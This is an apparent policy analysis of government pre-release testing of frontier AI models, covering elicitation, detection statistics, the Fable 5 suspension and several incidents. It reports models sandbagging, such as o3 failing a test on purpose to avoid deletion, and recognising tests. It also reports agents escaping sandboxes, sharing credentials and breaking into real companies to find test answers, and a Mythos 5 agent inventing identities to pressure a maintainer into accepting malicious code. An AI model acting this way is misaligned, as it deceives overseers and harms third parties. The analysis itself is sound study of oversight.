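A clearance requirement would affect foreign researchers most. American AI companies employ experts from around the world and would have to seek exemptions for foreign staff or restrict important research to Americans. One of Reuters' sources said that some non-American cryptographers could lose permission to read their own work if the government classified it.

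This would be unfair to the researchers, and the companies would lose expertise. Researchers in Belgium developed both AES and the attack on SIKE. A foreign expert who lost access to an American project might also take a job at a laboratory abroad, where the NSA would not see the results first.

### Why the government learned of the weaknesses

The companies say their own researchers found the weaknesses and then reported them. No public source credits the NSA's classified benchmark or any other government test with finding them. Executive Order 14409 did not require the companies to report a mathematical discovery. The case is therefore good evidence that a confidential channel from companies to the government is valuable, but not that government testers would have found the weaknesses themselves.

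The NSA contributed after the companies came forward. It had the expertise to judge what they had found and could issue a warning that network operators would take seriously. VandeHei calls the cooperation "smart, proactive thinking". The outcome was better than if the companies had published the attacks or told nobody.

How much the NSA learned from the companies' reports depends on what it already knew. Soghoian raises the possibility that it had found the same weaknesses earlier, but only people with access to classified information could know whether it had. There is no public evidence that it had, though it had kept such knowledge to itself before, in the case of DES. If it did so again here, it learned from the reports mainly that others were catching up.

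The companies also had unusually good reasons to disclose the flaws. They depend on the same encryption as everyone else, and the flaws were not in their own products. A developer that found its model could deceive testers, or help someone make a weapon, would have more to lose by reporting it, because the government might delay the model. The companies' openness about flaws in other people's work is therefore weak evidence of how open they would be about their own systems.

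Even so, reporting had drawbacks for the companies. After they came forward, the NSA asked them to stop a line of research and drew up rules that could restrict their staff and customers. The next company to make such a discovery will know this, and a rival that keeps quiet could continue its work. The NSA also heard only from developers that chose to report, so it may not know if a foreign laboratory or a smaller American one has found the same weaknesses.

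How quickly the channel worked is also unclear. The companies say they reported the weaknesses "promptly", but they are withholding the exact dates of discovery. If the private conversations began by late September, at least ten weeks passed before the public warning. But VandeHei's account of the summer is about unexpectedly fast progress, and the companies may have found the specific weaknesses later. Without the dates, outsiders cannot tell how much of the wait came from the companies and how much from the government.

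## What can a short classified test detect?

If a company does not disclose a danger, government testers have at most 30 days to find it themselves. Their chances depend on which kind of test they run, how hard they try to elicit the dangerous behavior, and what they know that the developer does not.

### Capability, safeguards and conduct

A capability test measures the most a model can do, for example whether it can break into a defended network when someone tells it to. Developers give CAISI versions with weaker safeguards for this testing, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. The result shows how much harm is possible if the safeguards fail or someone steals the model. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) argues that this test is worth running even if bypassing the safeguards seems extremely unlikely,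 because people need to prepare for the worst case.

In a safeguard test, the testers leave the safeguards on and record how long it takes to find a bypass and how many tasks it works on. Testers cannot infer the strength of a model's safeguards from its capabilities, or the reverse, because a very capable model may have strong safeguards and a less capable one may have almost none.

A conduct test, which researchers often call a propensity test, measures what a model does when nobody has asked it to do harm. Testers might give it an ordinary job in a simulated company and watch whether it exceeds its permissions. In September 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. A supply-chain attack tampers with software that other people will install. A capability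 test might have shown that the model could carry out such attacks, but not that it would do so without permission.

The classified benchmark, as the order in the Federal Register describes it, is a capability test. A model could therefore score low and still have poor safeguards or tend to exceed its instructions. The agencies may also test safeguards and conduct during the 30 days, but the government has not published a list of its tests.

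### Why a weak effort understates capability

A capability test is reliable only if testers elicit the model's abilities well. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) says testers should look for the score a model could reach with about as much extra training, better prompting or added computing power as a motivated bad actor would use. If they do less, a low score may just reflect their own lack of effort. *Frontier Lag* (2026) calls a capability claim without details of the elicitation "really just a claim about a testing configuration". It cites work by METR, an independent evaluation group, which found that on certain tasks the elicitation method made much more difference than the model version.

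The effect of computing power is the easiest to measure. Models read and write text in small pieces called tokens, and testers usually cap the number of tokens a model may use on each task. AISI's *More compute, more capability* raised the cap on a set of cyber tasks from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million. At the lower cap, the best models had an 80% chance of completing tasks that take a skilled person about two hours. At the higher cap, they had the same chance of completing tasks that take about 14 hours. If a government had set its threshold at eight hours of skilled work, the same model would have passed at the lower cap and failed at the higher one.

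A cap on tokens cuts off the longest tasks first, and these are often the ones that matter most for security. One of AISI's simulated attacks would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget under 30 million tokens. In *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, AISI's earlier work with the security company Irregular, models solved about 8% of the institute's tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million tokens to 50 million. Newer models also gain more from extra computing power than older ones did, so a cap that was adequate for last year's models may be too low for this year's.

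Individual runs are cheap. At the 50-million-token limit, AISI paid about $10 for an average run and less than $60 for the most expensive. But success rates rose by about the same amount each time the budget doubled, so each further gain of that size costs twice as much as the one before. A reliable estimate also needs many tasks and several attempts at each.

More computing power helps most when a model can check its own work, for instance by running an exploit to see if it succeeds. On a benchmark of medical questions, AISI found that every model's score levelled off within its usual budget. However, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that extra computing power may appear useless because the test's rules prevent the model from using it.

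Testers have no obvious stopping point, since someone can always find another way to improve a model's performance. It is therefore sensible to treat each score as a lower bound and set the threshold with a safety margin. The government has not said how large a budget its testers use or whether the classified threshold includes a margin. Without those two facts, even a result below the threshold would be hard to interpret.

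### What classified knowledge adds

Government testers have some advantages that extra computing power cannot provide. They can test a model against real targets, and they know more than private testers about what foreign adversaries can already do. They also know which details would be most useful to someone building a weapon.

Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) relays a *New York Times* report that the NSA was experimentally using versions of Anthropic's Mythos to test the defences of American military networks, and evaluating how well the model could find weaknesses in networks belonging to China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. A private tester would have to build an imitation of such a network and guess at its defences. However, the report does not establish that the NSA tests models this way in the pre-release review.

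The best-documented example of classified knowledge improving AI safety is Anthropic's work with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Energy Department responsible for the country's nuclear weapons. NNSA staff spent a year in a secure environment trying to get dangerous information out of Anthropic's Claude models. They then gave the company a list of signs that distinguish a worrying conversation about nuclear weapons from a harmless one about energy, medicine or policy. The NNSA wrote the list at a classification level that allowed Anthropic's staff to read it.

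Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, an AI system that sorts conversations into categories. The company announced it on 21 August 2025, according to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025). The NNSA had secrets to keep and Anthropic had to protect its users' data, so Anthropic tested the classifier on hundreds of artificial prompts it had generated from NNSA examples. The NNSA checked that the classifier's scores matched the expected answers.

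Anthropic reported that, on these prompts, the classifier detected 94.8% of the queries about nuclear weapons with no false alarms, and that 96.2% of its labels were correct overall. When events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, however, it flagged some real conversations that were only about those events. A second tool, which summarised flagged conversations in groups, identified these as harmless. The classifier also caught suspicious prompts from Anthropic's own testers, who did not know that it was running.

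The case shows that an agency can use secret knowledge in a commercial product without making it public. But the classifier monitors a model in use, so its accuracy doesn't directly measure how well a government could test a model before release. The published figures also depend on the NNSA's list. If a sign of danger was missing from the list, it was probably missing from the artificial prompts too, and only someone with access to the secrets could notice.

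### How much a clean result rules out

Some simple mathematics shows how much a test without any finds can prove. Suppose that testers make n attempts to find a danger, and each attempt has a probability p of succeeding. The probability that all of them fail is (1 - p)^n, so the chance of at least one find is:

1 - (1 - p)^n

Testers who have found nothing after n attempts can use the formula to work out how large p might still be. They solve (1 - p)^n = 0.05, which gives the value of p at which all n attempts would find nothing only 5% of the time. When n is large, this value is about 3/n. Statisticians call it a 95% upper bound because a higher rate would have produced at least one find more than 95% of the time.

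Suppose about 17 people test a model's safeguards full time for a month, or 3,000 hours in total, and find no bypass. The upper bound on the rate of finds is then 3/3,000, or one per 1,000 hours. If attackers spend a million hours on the released model, they might find nothing, but the test cannot rule out an expected 1,000 finds.

A rarer flaw would probably escape the testers. If it takes 10,000 hours on average to find, they have only a 26% chance of finding it in 3,000 hours, whereas a million hours of attempts would uncover it about 100 times. A single discovery could be enough, because the finder can publish it.

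The calculation unrealistically assumes that every hour is an independent and equally good attempt. Members of a team share training, tools and ideas, so a method that fails for one will often fail for the others. If the 3,000 hours were equivalent to only 300 independent hours, the upper bound would be one find per 100 hours, or 10,000 in a million hours. It also matters whether the hours are spent on one long attempt or many short ones. Some successes in AISI's cyber tests came only after a model had worked on one task for a long time, and ten short attempts might all have stopped too early.

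The formula can also overstate what the public is likely to find, because an hour of an NSA specialist's time may be worth many hours of an amateur's. Expertise helps less if the specialists all overlook the same approach, because more hours of the same work would not reveal it.

The formula also applies to the nuclear classifier, which raised no false alarms on harmless prompts. Anthropic used more than 300 artificial prompts, according to FedScoop. Since all the classifier's errors were misses, the published percentages imply that a little over a quarter of the prompts were harmless, or about 80 if the total was 300. Zero false alarms in 80 prompts is still compatible with a true false-alarm rate of nearly 4%, even before allowing for the difference between artificial prompts and real conversations.

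### Why most flagged models could be harmless

False alarms matter most when dangerous models are rare. Suppose a government reviews 1,000 models and 5% of them are dangerous. Its test catches 80% of the dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of the rest.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Harmless | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

Only 40 of the 135 flagged models, about 30%, are dangerous. The test correctly passes most harmless models, but there are so many of them that a small error rate produces more false alarms than correct warnings. Of the 865 models that pass, 10 are dangerous, or about 1.2%.

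Such a test would be useful, because a pass lowers the chance that a model is dangerous from 5% to 1.2% and a flag raises it to 30%. A flag therefore justifies a closer look at the model, but it is a weak reason to keep the model off the market indefinitely. If the government gave flagged models a second test that was just as accurate but made unrelated errors, 77% of those that failed both would be dangerous. But if only those models were blocked, 18 of the 50 dangerous models would get through instead of 10. Repeating the first test would help much less, because it would tend to make the same mistakes again.

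These results depend heavily on the share of dangerous models. If half the models were dangerous, 89% of the flagged models would be dangerous, but so would 18% of the models that passed. The American framework reportedly covers only state-of-the-art closed models, so the share could be well above 5%. Nobody outside the review has the data to estimate it.

A lower threshold catches more of the dangerous models but also stops more of the harmless ones, so officials have to decide which error they would rather make. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) warns that no outside party with the technical expertise can catch errors, because the NSA director controls both the standard and its application.

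Even the NSA may not know its own error rates. To measure them, it would need many models whose true danger it had established in some other way, and developers release only a limited number of frontier models a year. If ten models passed and all of them turned out to be harmless, the true share of dangerous models among those that pass could still be as high as 26%, at the same 95% level. (The 3/n shortcut gives 30%, because it is less exact for small numbers.)

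### What a cyber test before release leaves out

A test's error rate doesn't account for dangers that the testers never look for or models that they never receive. Refusals by developers, narrow criteria and too short a review could all leave gaps. The Congressional Research Service noted in July 2026 that the order relies on existing budgets and doesn't make clear what resources will be available to build the benchmark.

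Narrow criteria are the easiest gap to demonstrate, because a cyber benchmark does not measure whether a model can help someone develop biological weapons. Even tests for that danger can be inconclusive. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that several companies released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop such weapons.

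A review before release can also come too late. Axios reported that officials want developers to submit near-final versions. By then, the developers' own staff may have been using earlier versions for months, when a spy could have stolen the model or an employee could have misused it. The encryption weaknesses show how much an unreleased model can do.

A review can also come too early. Bengio and colleagues report that improvements increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after a model's initial training. These include refining the model for a particular kind of task and giving an unchanged model more computing power for each answer. Users can also connect it to new tools. A model below the threshold in August could therefore be above it by December, even if its developer had not altered it.

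*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* warns that someone could discover a new technique which shows that a widely available model never had adequate safeguards. Falling prices can have a similar effect. AISI expects that as tokens get cheaper, more people will be able to afford the large budgets that bring out a model's full abilities. It is not publicly known whether the American framework requires a new review after an update, or how large a change would trigger one.

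Thirty days may be more than enough to run an existing benchmark, because testers can run thousands of automated attempts in parallel. It is more likely to be too short when they notice something unexpected and have to design a new test, run it and interpret the result. A fixed period therefore makes the agencies more likely to catch dangers they knew about before the model arrived than new ones.

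### Models that never reach the testers

Christopher Koopman, who heads the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, pointed out in a post quoted by Breaking Defense (2026) that developers can decline to join the programme but cannot refuse the "covered frontier model" label. In practice, the agency would have little basis for deciding whether to apply the label without access to the model. If a developer declines, serious testing probably has to wait until the model is on sale.

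It is unclear how many developers have declined, if any. Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, said at a public event in August that "we want access to all the models", but Defense One reported that he did not name the companies involved or say whether any had supplied an unreleased system. Sources told Axios that many companies with less advanced models would probably be left out of the framework. Excluding them is reasonable if their models can do nothing new, but confirming that requires testing the models.

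Foreign developers have even less reason to take part. Joseph Hoefer of Monument Advocacy said in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) that the framework "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen", advanced open models from the Chinese companies Moonshot and Alibaba. American companies may cooperate to stay on good terms with their government, but another source said "China doesn't care about that."

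The exemption for open-weight models accounts for only part of this gap. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, told Axios that there is "a huge overlap" between the best open-source models and the best Chinese ones. Most of the leading open models would therefore stay outside a voluntary American review even if the government dropped the exemption, as officials told companies it might. The change would mainly affect American developers of open models, who can now release a model without any review.

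The NSA can still download an open-weight model the day it appears, study it for as long as it likes and warn people about what it finds. But it cannot stop the model from spreading, and it cannot rely on the developer's safeguards because anyone with the parameters can easily remove them with further training. For Chinese models, the administration has considered trade restrictions and an official advisory against using them. Those measures might reduce their use in the United States, but would not give American testers access before release or keep the models from attackers elsewhere.

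### Models that recognise a test

Even when testers get the right model and look for the right danger, they have to assume that it behaves in the test as it would in use. That assumption has become less safe. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models the records of 413 tests and 333 real uses and asked them which were which. They calculated how often a model would rate a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real use. The models scored between 76% and 89%, compared with 50% for guessing, and the newest model from each of the three big American developers did better than its predecessors.

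This measures what models can recognise when asked directly. They may not think about it unprompted, and doing so may not change their behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, also treats recognition and changed behaviour as separate questions. It concludes that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness the benchmarks measure.

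There is some evidence that models act on this knowledge. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), describes a 2025 experiment in which OpenAI and the evaluation company Apollo Research gave the model o3 a chemistry test. A hidden note said that high-scoring models would be deleted. o3 worked out the correct answers and then deliberately failed the test. This shows that a capable model can get a low score, but the experiment doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary tests, because the experimenters had set up the incentive to fail.

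If a model deliberately underperforms in a capability test, the test misses what the model can do. In a conduct test, a model may behave better than it normally would because it recognises the test, or worse because it recognises that nothing in the simulation is real. There is therefore some doubt about how well AISI's simulations of GPT-6 Astra predict the model's behaviour in real work.

Strong elicitation partly protects a classified cyber benchmark against models that hold back, since the methods that bring out a model's full ability can also expose one that is underperforming on purpose. Models may also find real targets and unpublished tasks harder to recognise as tests than public benchmarks, but this is a guess that should be tested. Li and colleagues recommend measuring how easily models recognise each safety test and reporting the figure alongside the test's results. The NSA could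 do this for its benchmark without revealing any of the questions.

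## What has government testing of AI models caught and missed so far?

The public record of government testing is short, and developers wrote most of it. Testing was more open at first. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* describes how the American and British institutes jointly tested o1 before its release on 5 December 2024 and published a technical report. For later cases, outsiders have had to rely largely on companies' blog posts and anonymous officials.

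Some government tests mainly confirm what a developer already knows. Anthropic's Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, solved 73% of AISI's expert-level hacking exercises, according to a summary of the institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026). It was also the first model to complete a simulated 32-step takeover of a company network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model. Anthropic was already withholding the model because of its hacking ability, so AISI independently measured a known danger. Cases in which testers catch something the developer overlooked are better evidence of what a review adds.

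### The flaws that CAISI and AISI found in 2025

CAISI's best-documented catch was in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer and visits websites for its user. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes two previously unknown flaws that, in some circumstances, could have let a skilled attacker take control of the computers available to the agent and impersonate the user on other websites. CAISI's team first thought that OpenAI's other protections made the flaws useless. The team then combined the flaws with a way of hijacking the agent, and the full attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of hearing about them.

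CAISI's early access to ChatGPT Agent helped its team learn how the product worked, and the team later attacked the released version. OpenAI does not say exactly when the team found the flaws, but the order of events suggests it was after the July 2025 launch. If so, a review that stopped on release day would have missed them.

AISI worked with OpenAI for longer, from May 2025 until the release of GPT-5 in August. Its team attacked the safeguards meant to stop ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 from helping with biological weapons. The two sides met about once a week, and OpenAI strengthened the safeguards between rounds. AISI submitted more than a dozen detailed reports, and its findings included universal bypasses of the monitoring systems. OpenAI gave the testers prototypes, the written reasoning of its monitoring models, and versions of its models without some of their guardrails. It also switched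 off the system that bans suspicious accounts. According to OpenAI, by the end a universal bypass of the whole system required sophisticated techniques and set off so many warnings that an ordinary attacker would probably have been banned before succeeding.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) gives a similar account. The two institutes tested several versions of the classifiers that protect models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and found weaknesses both before and after deployment. Anthropic redesigned the safeguards after one universal bypass, because a patch would have left related weaknesses open. It concluded that repeated testing finds more complex flaws than a single evaluation does. It did not say how many flaws the institutes found, how many of those they found before release, or how long they spent testing.

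The agencies published almost nothing themselves. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) and AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* are each a few paragraphs long and refer readers to the companies' posts for details. Those posts give some success rates and repair times but no method that an outsider could repeat, which is sensible for attacks on products in use. The companies also chose which flaws to describe, mostly ones they had already fixed.

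Even so, this is the best public evidence that government testers can find serious problems that developers have missed. Both companies admitted to flaws in their own products, and both agencies endorsed the accounts. But the testers had months of repeated access and attacked safeguards and products. The 2026 classified review lasts at most 30 days and centres on a benchmark of cyber capability, so these successes do not show that it would work equally well.

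### The launch and suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work. Fable 5 went to the public. Its safeguards included classifiers that block hacking requests, which Anthropic had deliberately set to block many harmless requests as well.

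In the weeks before launch, the US government, AISI, several private organisations and Anthropic's own staff attacked Fable's safeguards for thousands of hours in total, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. None of them found a universal bypass. Anthropic did not break down the hours, so the government may have done much of the work or very little. The detection calculations also show that even if testers find no bypass in a few thousand hours, users can find one many times once millions of people have the model.

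It is unclear what the government concluded from its tests. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had approved Fable 5 for deployment (iTnews, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*). A similar source told Axios only that Anthropic had announced the date several times and the government had not objected (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). Trump had signed the executive order a week before the launch, and the framework under it did not exist yet, so nobody had defined what counted as approval. Multiple sources told Fox Business that officials had made clear this would be the order's first test case (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

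On Thursday evening, Amazon told administration officials that its researchers had got around Fable's safeguards. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and its main cloud provider. According to Axios, at least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning. Fox Business reported that Amazon and five other companies had found the bypass. It is unclear from the two reports whether each company found it independently. Six separate discoveries would be much stronger evidence of a serious flaw than six calls about one discovery. Amazon said only that governments often ask its advice on security risks and that it keeps such conversations private.

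The administration and Anthropic give different accounts of Friday 12 June. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at the company described a 1 p.m. call in which it was given 90 minutes to take both models down and no details of the threat. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received an export-control directive barring all foreign nationals, including those on its own staff, from both models. The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone, three days after Fable 5 was released.

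### What the government said about the danger

The official reason for the controls was an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use or obtain the models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave this reason in the letter imposing the controls, according to Reuters, which saw a copy. Anthropic said the letter contained no specific details of the concern.

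David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers, gave a fuller account the next day. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) reproduces part of his post. After talking to people inside and outside the government, Sacks believed that a trusted partner had broken through the guardrails between Fable and the unrestricted cyber capabilities of Mythos. He also believed that the administration then asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the company had never refused to fix anything. After the dispute ended, Trump said of Amodei, "He responded very responsibly," TechSpot reported.

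Tom's Hardware also relays a Semafor report that the White House acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic replied that officials had not raised this in their conversations about the bypass. The suspicion would help explain why the government suspended Mythos 5 as well as Fable 5. The bypass of Fable's safeguards made no difference to trusted partners who already had the version with fewer safeguards, but access by a China-linked group would have been a reason to restrict both models.

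### What the bypass made possible

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says Amazon's researchers got Fable to identify a number of software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. Anthropic then gave other models the same problems. Several less capable models found the same flaws, and all eight that Anthropic tried on the exploit could reproduce it, including its own Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7.

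Two outside experts broadly agreed with Anthropic. Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, read Amazon's report after Anthropic shared it with her. She told Axios that the researchers had asked questions ordinary defenders would ask, and that the government's response "seems way out of line". Alex Stamos said in Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) that only the Mythos versions could turn such demonstrations into fully autonomous attacks. He added that Amazon did not claim that Fable could search the entire Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, for every security bug.

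More than 100 security specialists asked the government to lift the restrictions, according to ABC News' *Trump administration urged to ease restrictions on Anthropic AI models* (2026). They wrote that the Mythos models were "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws. But Anthropic says Mythos 5 does this more effectively than any other model. The specialists' argument is more convincing for what Amazon demonstrated than for everything the underlying model can do.

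### How the suspension ended

On 26 June Lutnick allowed named organisations to use Mythos 5 again. His department had evaluated "diversion risks", and he had determined that appropriate safeguards were in place, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He also cited "significant progress" in talks with Anthropic, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*.

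The department lifted the remaining restrictions on 30 June after reviewing its national security concerns (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). In his letter that day, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to "proactively detect and address security risks" (quoted in Expert Insights, *US Lifts Export Limitations On Anthropic AI Models*). Fable 5 returned the next day.

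By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that, by its own figures, blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. The classifier also flagged more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards, and technical staff to work alongside government testers.

Anthropic also says that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agree that they are "extraordinarily strong". If so, the government's testing unit thought highly of the old safeguards, whose failure had led the government to suspend the model. But only Anthropic has made this opinion public, and CAISI was reportedly ordered not to publish its evaluations.

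### A miss, a false alarm or a disagreement about severity

Some officials said the bypass opened the full cyber abilities of Mythos, according to Fox Business. If so, that would be close to a serious miss, because thousands of hours of testing before the launch had failed to reveal what Amazon found within two days of the launch. But the officials published no evidence for this, and Anthropic's comparison with other models and the opinions of Moussouris and Stamos suggest otherwise. The testers had been looking for a universal bypass, and Anthropic said on 30 June that nobody had yet found one.

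They may still have missed the narrow bypass. Anthropic does not say whether anyone had found a similar one before the launch. If the government knew of one, officials could have decided in advance whether such a bypass was acceptable. Even without an example, officials had reason to consider this because Anthropic had warned at the launch that narrow bypasses were likely.

The case for a false alarm is stronger. Other models on the market could do what Amazon had demonstrated, and the government took no action against them. An administration official told Axios that those models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar set by Mythos. That would be a good reason for concern about the bypass if it had given access to everything Mythos could do, but on the available technical evidence it gave access to only a small part.

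The end of the restrictions does not prove that the alarm was false. Sacks had said the government would lift them once Anthropic fixed the bypass, and a justified suspension would have ended the same way. The government may also have had secret evidence of Chinese access to Mythos, which could have justified the suspension regardless of how serious the bypass was.

Underneath the quarrel about facts was a disagreement about severity. On 12 June Anthropic argued that every developer's safeguards have narrow bypasses, so a government that recalled models for them would halt nearly all new releases. Sacks rejected this the next day, arguing that a way to operate a cyberweapon could hardly be anything but serious. Nobody had agreed on a standard before the launch. Anthropic has since proposed one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, which would score a bypass on four points:

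- how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many different kinds of attack it helps with
- how little effort an attacker needs to use it
- how easily someone could learn the technique

Based on Anthropic's description, Amazon's bypass would score low on the first two. It might score higher on the third, since Anthropic called the technique relatively simple. Developers have an interest in a lenient scale, but even with a lenient one, officials and the company would have been arguing about the same questions.

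Based on the public evidence, the bypass was probably a false alarm, and it led to a suspension because there was no agreed standard. That judgement could change, because most of the technical evidence comes from Anthropic and the government may have evidence it has not made public.

### The delayed launch of GPT-5.6 Sol

On the day Lutnick partly restored Mythos 5, OpenAI began the restricted release of GPT-5.6 Sol that the administration had requested. The government had approved the first customers, according to an Associated Press story on ABC News, *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026). The "green light" for a broad launch came about 12 days later.

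Neither side has said publicly what the government tested in that time, what it found or whether OpenAI changed anything as a result. Testers may have found a flaw that OpenAI quietly fixed, or they may have found nothing. Officials may also have just been cautious two weeks after the Fable affair. Without the findings, outsiders cannot tell whether the testing caught a problem or only caused an unnecessary delay.

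### AI agents that broke into real companies

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability, the models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards and isolated the models from the internet, except for an internal server from which they could install software. The models exploited an unknown flaw in that server's software, got online and searched Hugging Face for the answers to the test.

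OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to an internal research model called IM1. Agents that should have been working separately left one another messages on the server, shared login credentials and divided up the work. The first such message dates from 12 May, during training. An OpenAI team noticed the messages and some forbidden internet access later that month, but the leaders who dealt with the server's outage in July did not know how far the problem went. A security alert on 19 July led OpenAI to discover the break-in, three days after Hugging Face had publicly disclosed it.

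The test itself contributed to the danger. It had 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages. The agents responsible also used unusually large amounts of computing power for reasoning. Hard tasks and ample computing power make a capability test more informative, but here they also encouraged the models to look for illegitimate ways to succeed.

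A review tied to release would not have covered IM1, because OpenAI never intended to release it, and there is no public evidence that a government tester had seen it. GPT-5.6 Sol also took part in the break-in on a smaller scale, copying some private test data from Hugging Face. The government had held that model back and then cleared it. It was OpenAI's latest public model by 21 July, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI says its own AI models broke out of testing* (2026). OpenAI (2026) cites an AISI evaluation which found that models such as GPT-5.6 Sol could increasingly sustain long, complex cyber operations. The break-in does not show that the government was wrong to clear GPT-5.6 Sol, because the public version had safeguards that OpenAI had switched off for the test.

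OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search records of 141,006 of its own test runs. In six runs, Claude models had entered the real systems of three organisations, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that supplied the test environment, left them connected.

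Claude Opus 4.7 reached a database with several hundred rows of real data and continued even after identifying the target as real in its written reasoning. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems, including one belonging to a security company, and then used stolen credentials to get further into that company's systems. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one, but stopped after identifying it as real.

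The earliest of these incidents happened in April, but Anthropic found them only in late July. The two organisations it could reach had not noticed anything. Mythos 5 shares its underlying model with Fable 5, whose safeguards the US government and AISI had tested before the June launch. Anthropic does not date the Mythos 5 incident. If it happened before the launch, the evidence was already in the test records while the government was examining Fable 5's safeguards.

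### What AISI discovered in its own tests

AISI had a similar incident between 25 and 28 July. It ran hacking exercises with seven models, gave them internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

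In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several identities to pressure a maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real harm, but wrote that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

This was a catch, because AISI documented dangerous conduct that nobody had reported from earlier tests of these models, and published its findings within about a week. But it came seven weeks after Anthropic released Mythos 5, and partly by luck. Nobody was monitoring the test as it ran, and AISI discovered the conduct because its security staff noticed unusual data leaving the building's research systems. Some tasks were also misconfigured, so the agent wrongly believed it could not succeed within the rules. AISI has not established when the agents thought they were in a simulation,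 and the public cannot buy the models in the configuration AISI used.

The White House's response was mostly secret. Tucker (2026) reports in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* that in August it was working with companies on undisclosed safety measures, while lawmakers criticised its "ad-hoc" approach.

In September, Anthropic did not let AISI test the next version, Mythos 5.1, before release. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) relays this from the *Financial Times*. In Anthropic's own simulations, Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30% of runs, down from roughly 80% for Mythos 5. AISI was well placed to check that improvement, but could not do so before launch. The reason for Anthropic's decision is not public. Only selected US organisations could use Mythos 5.1, but Anthropic had let AISI test Mythos 5 despite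 similar limits.

### OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

The clearest public case of a developer stopping a release because of test results did not depend on a government review. OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, September 2026). Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model acts as its operators intend. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to its authorised tasks.

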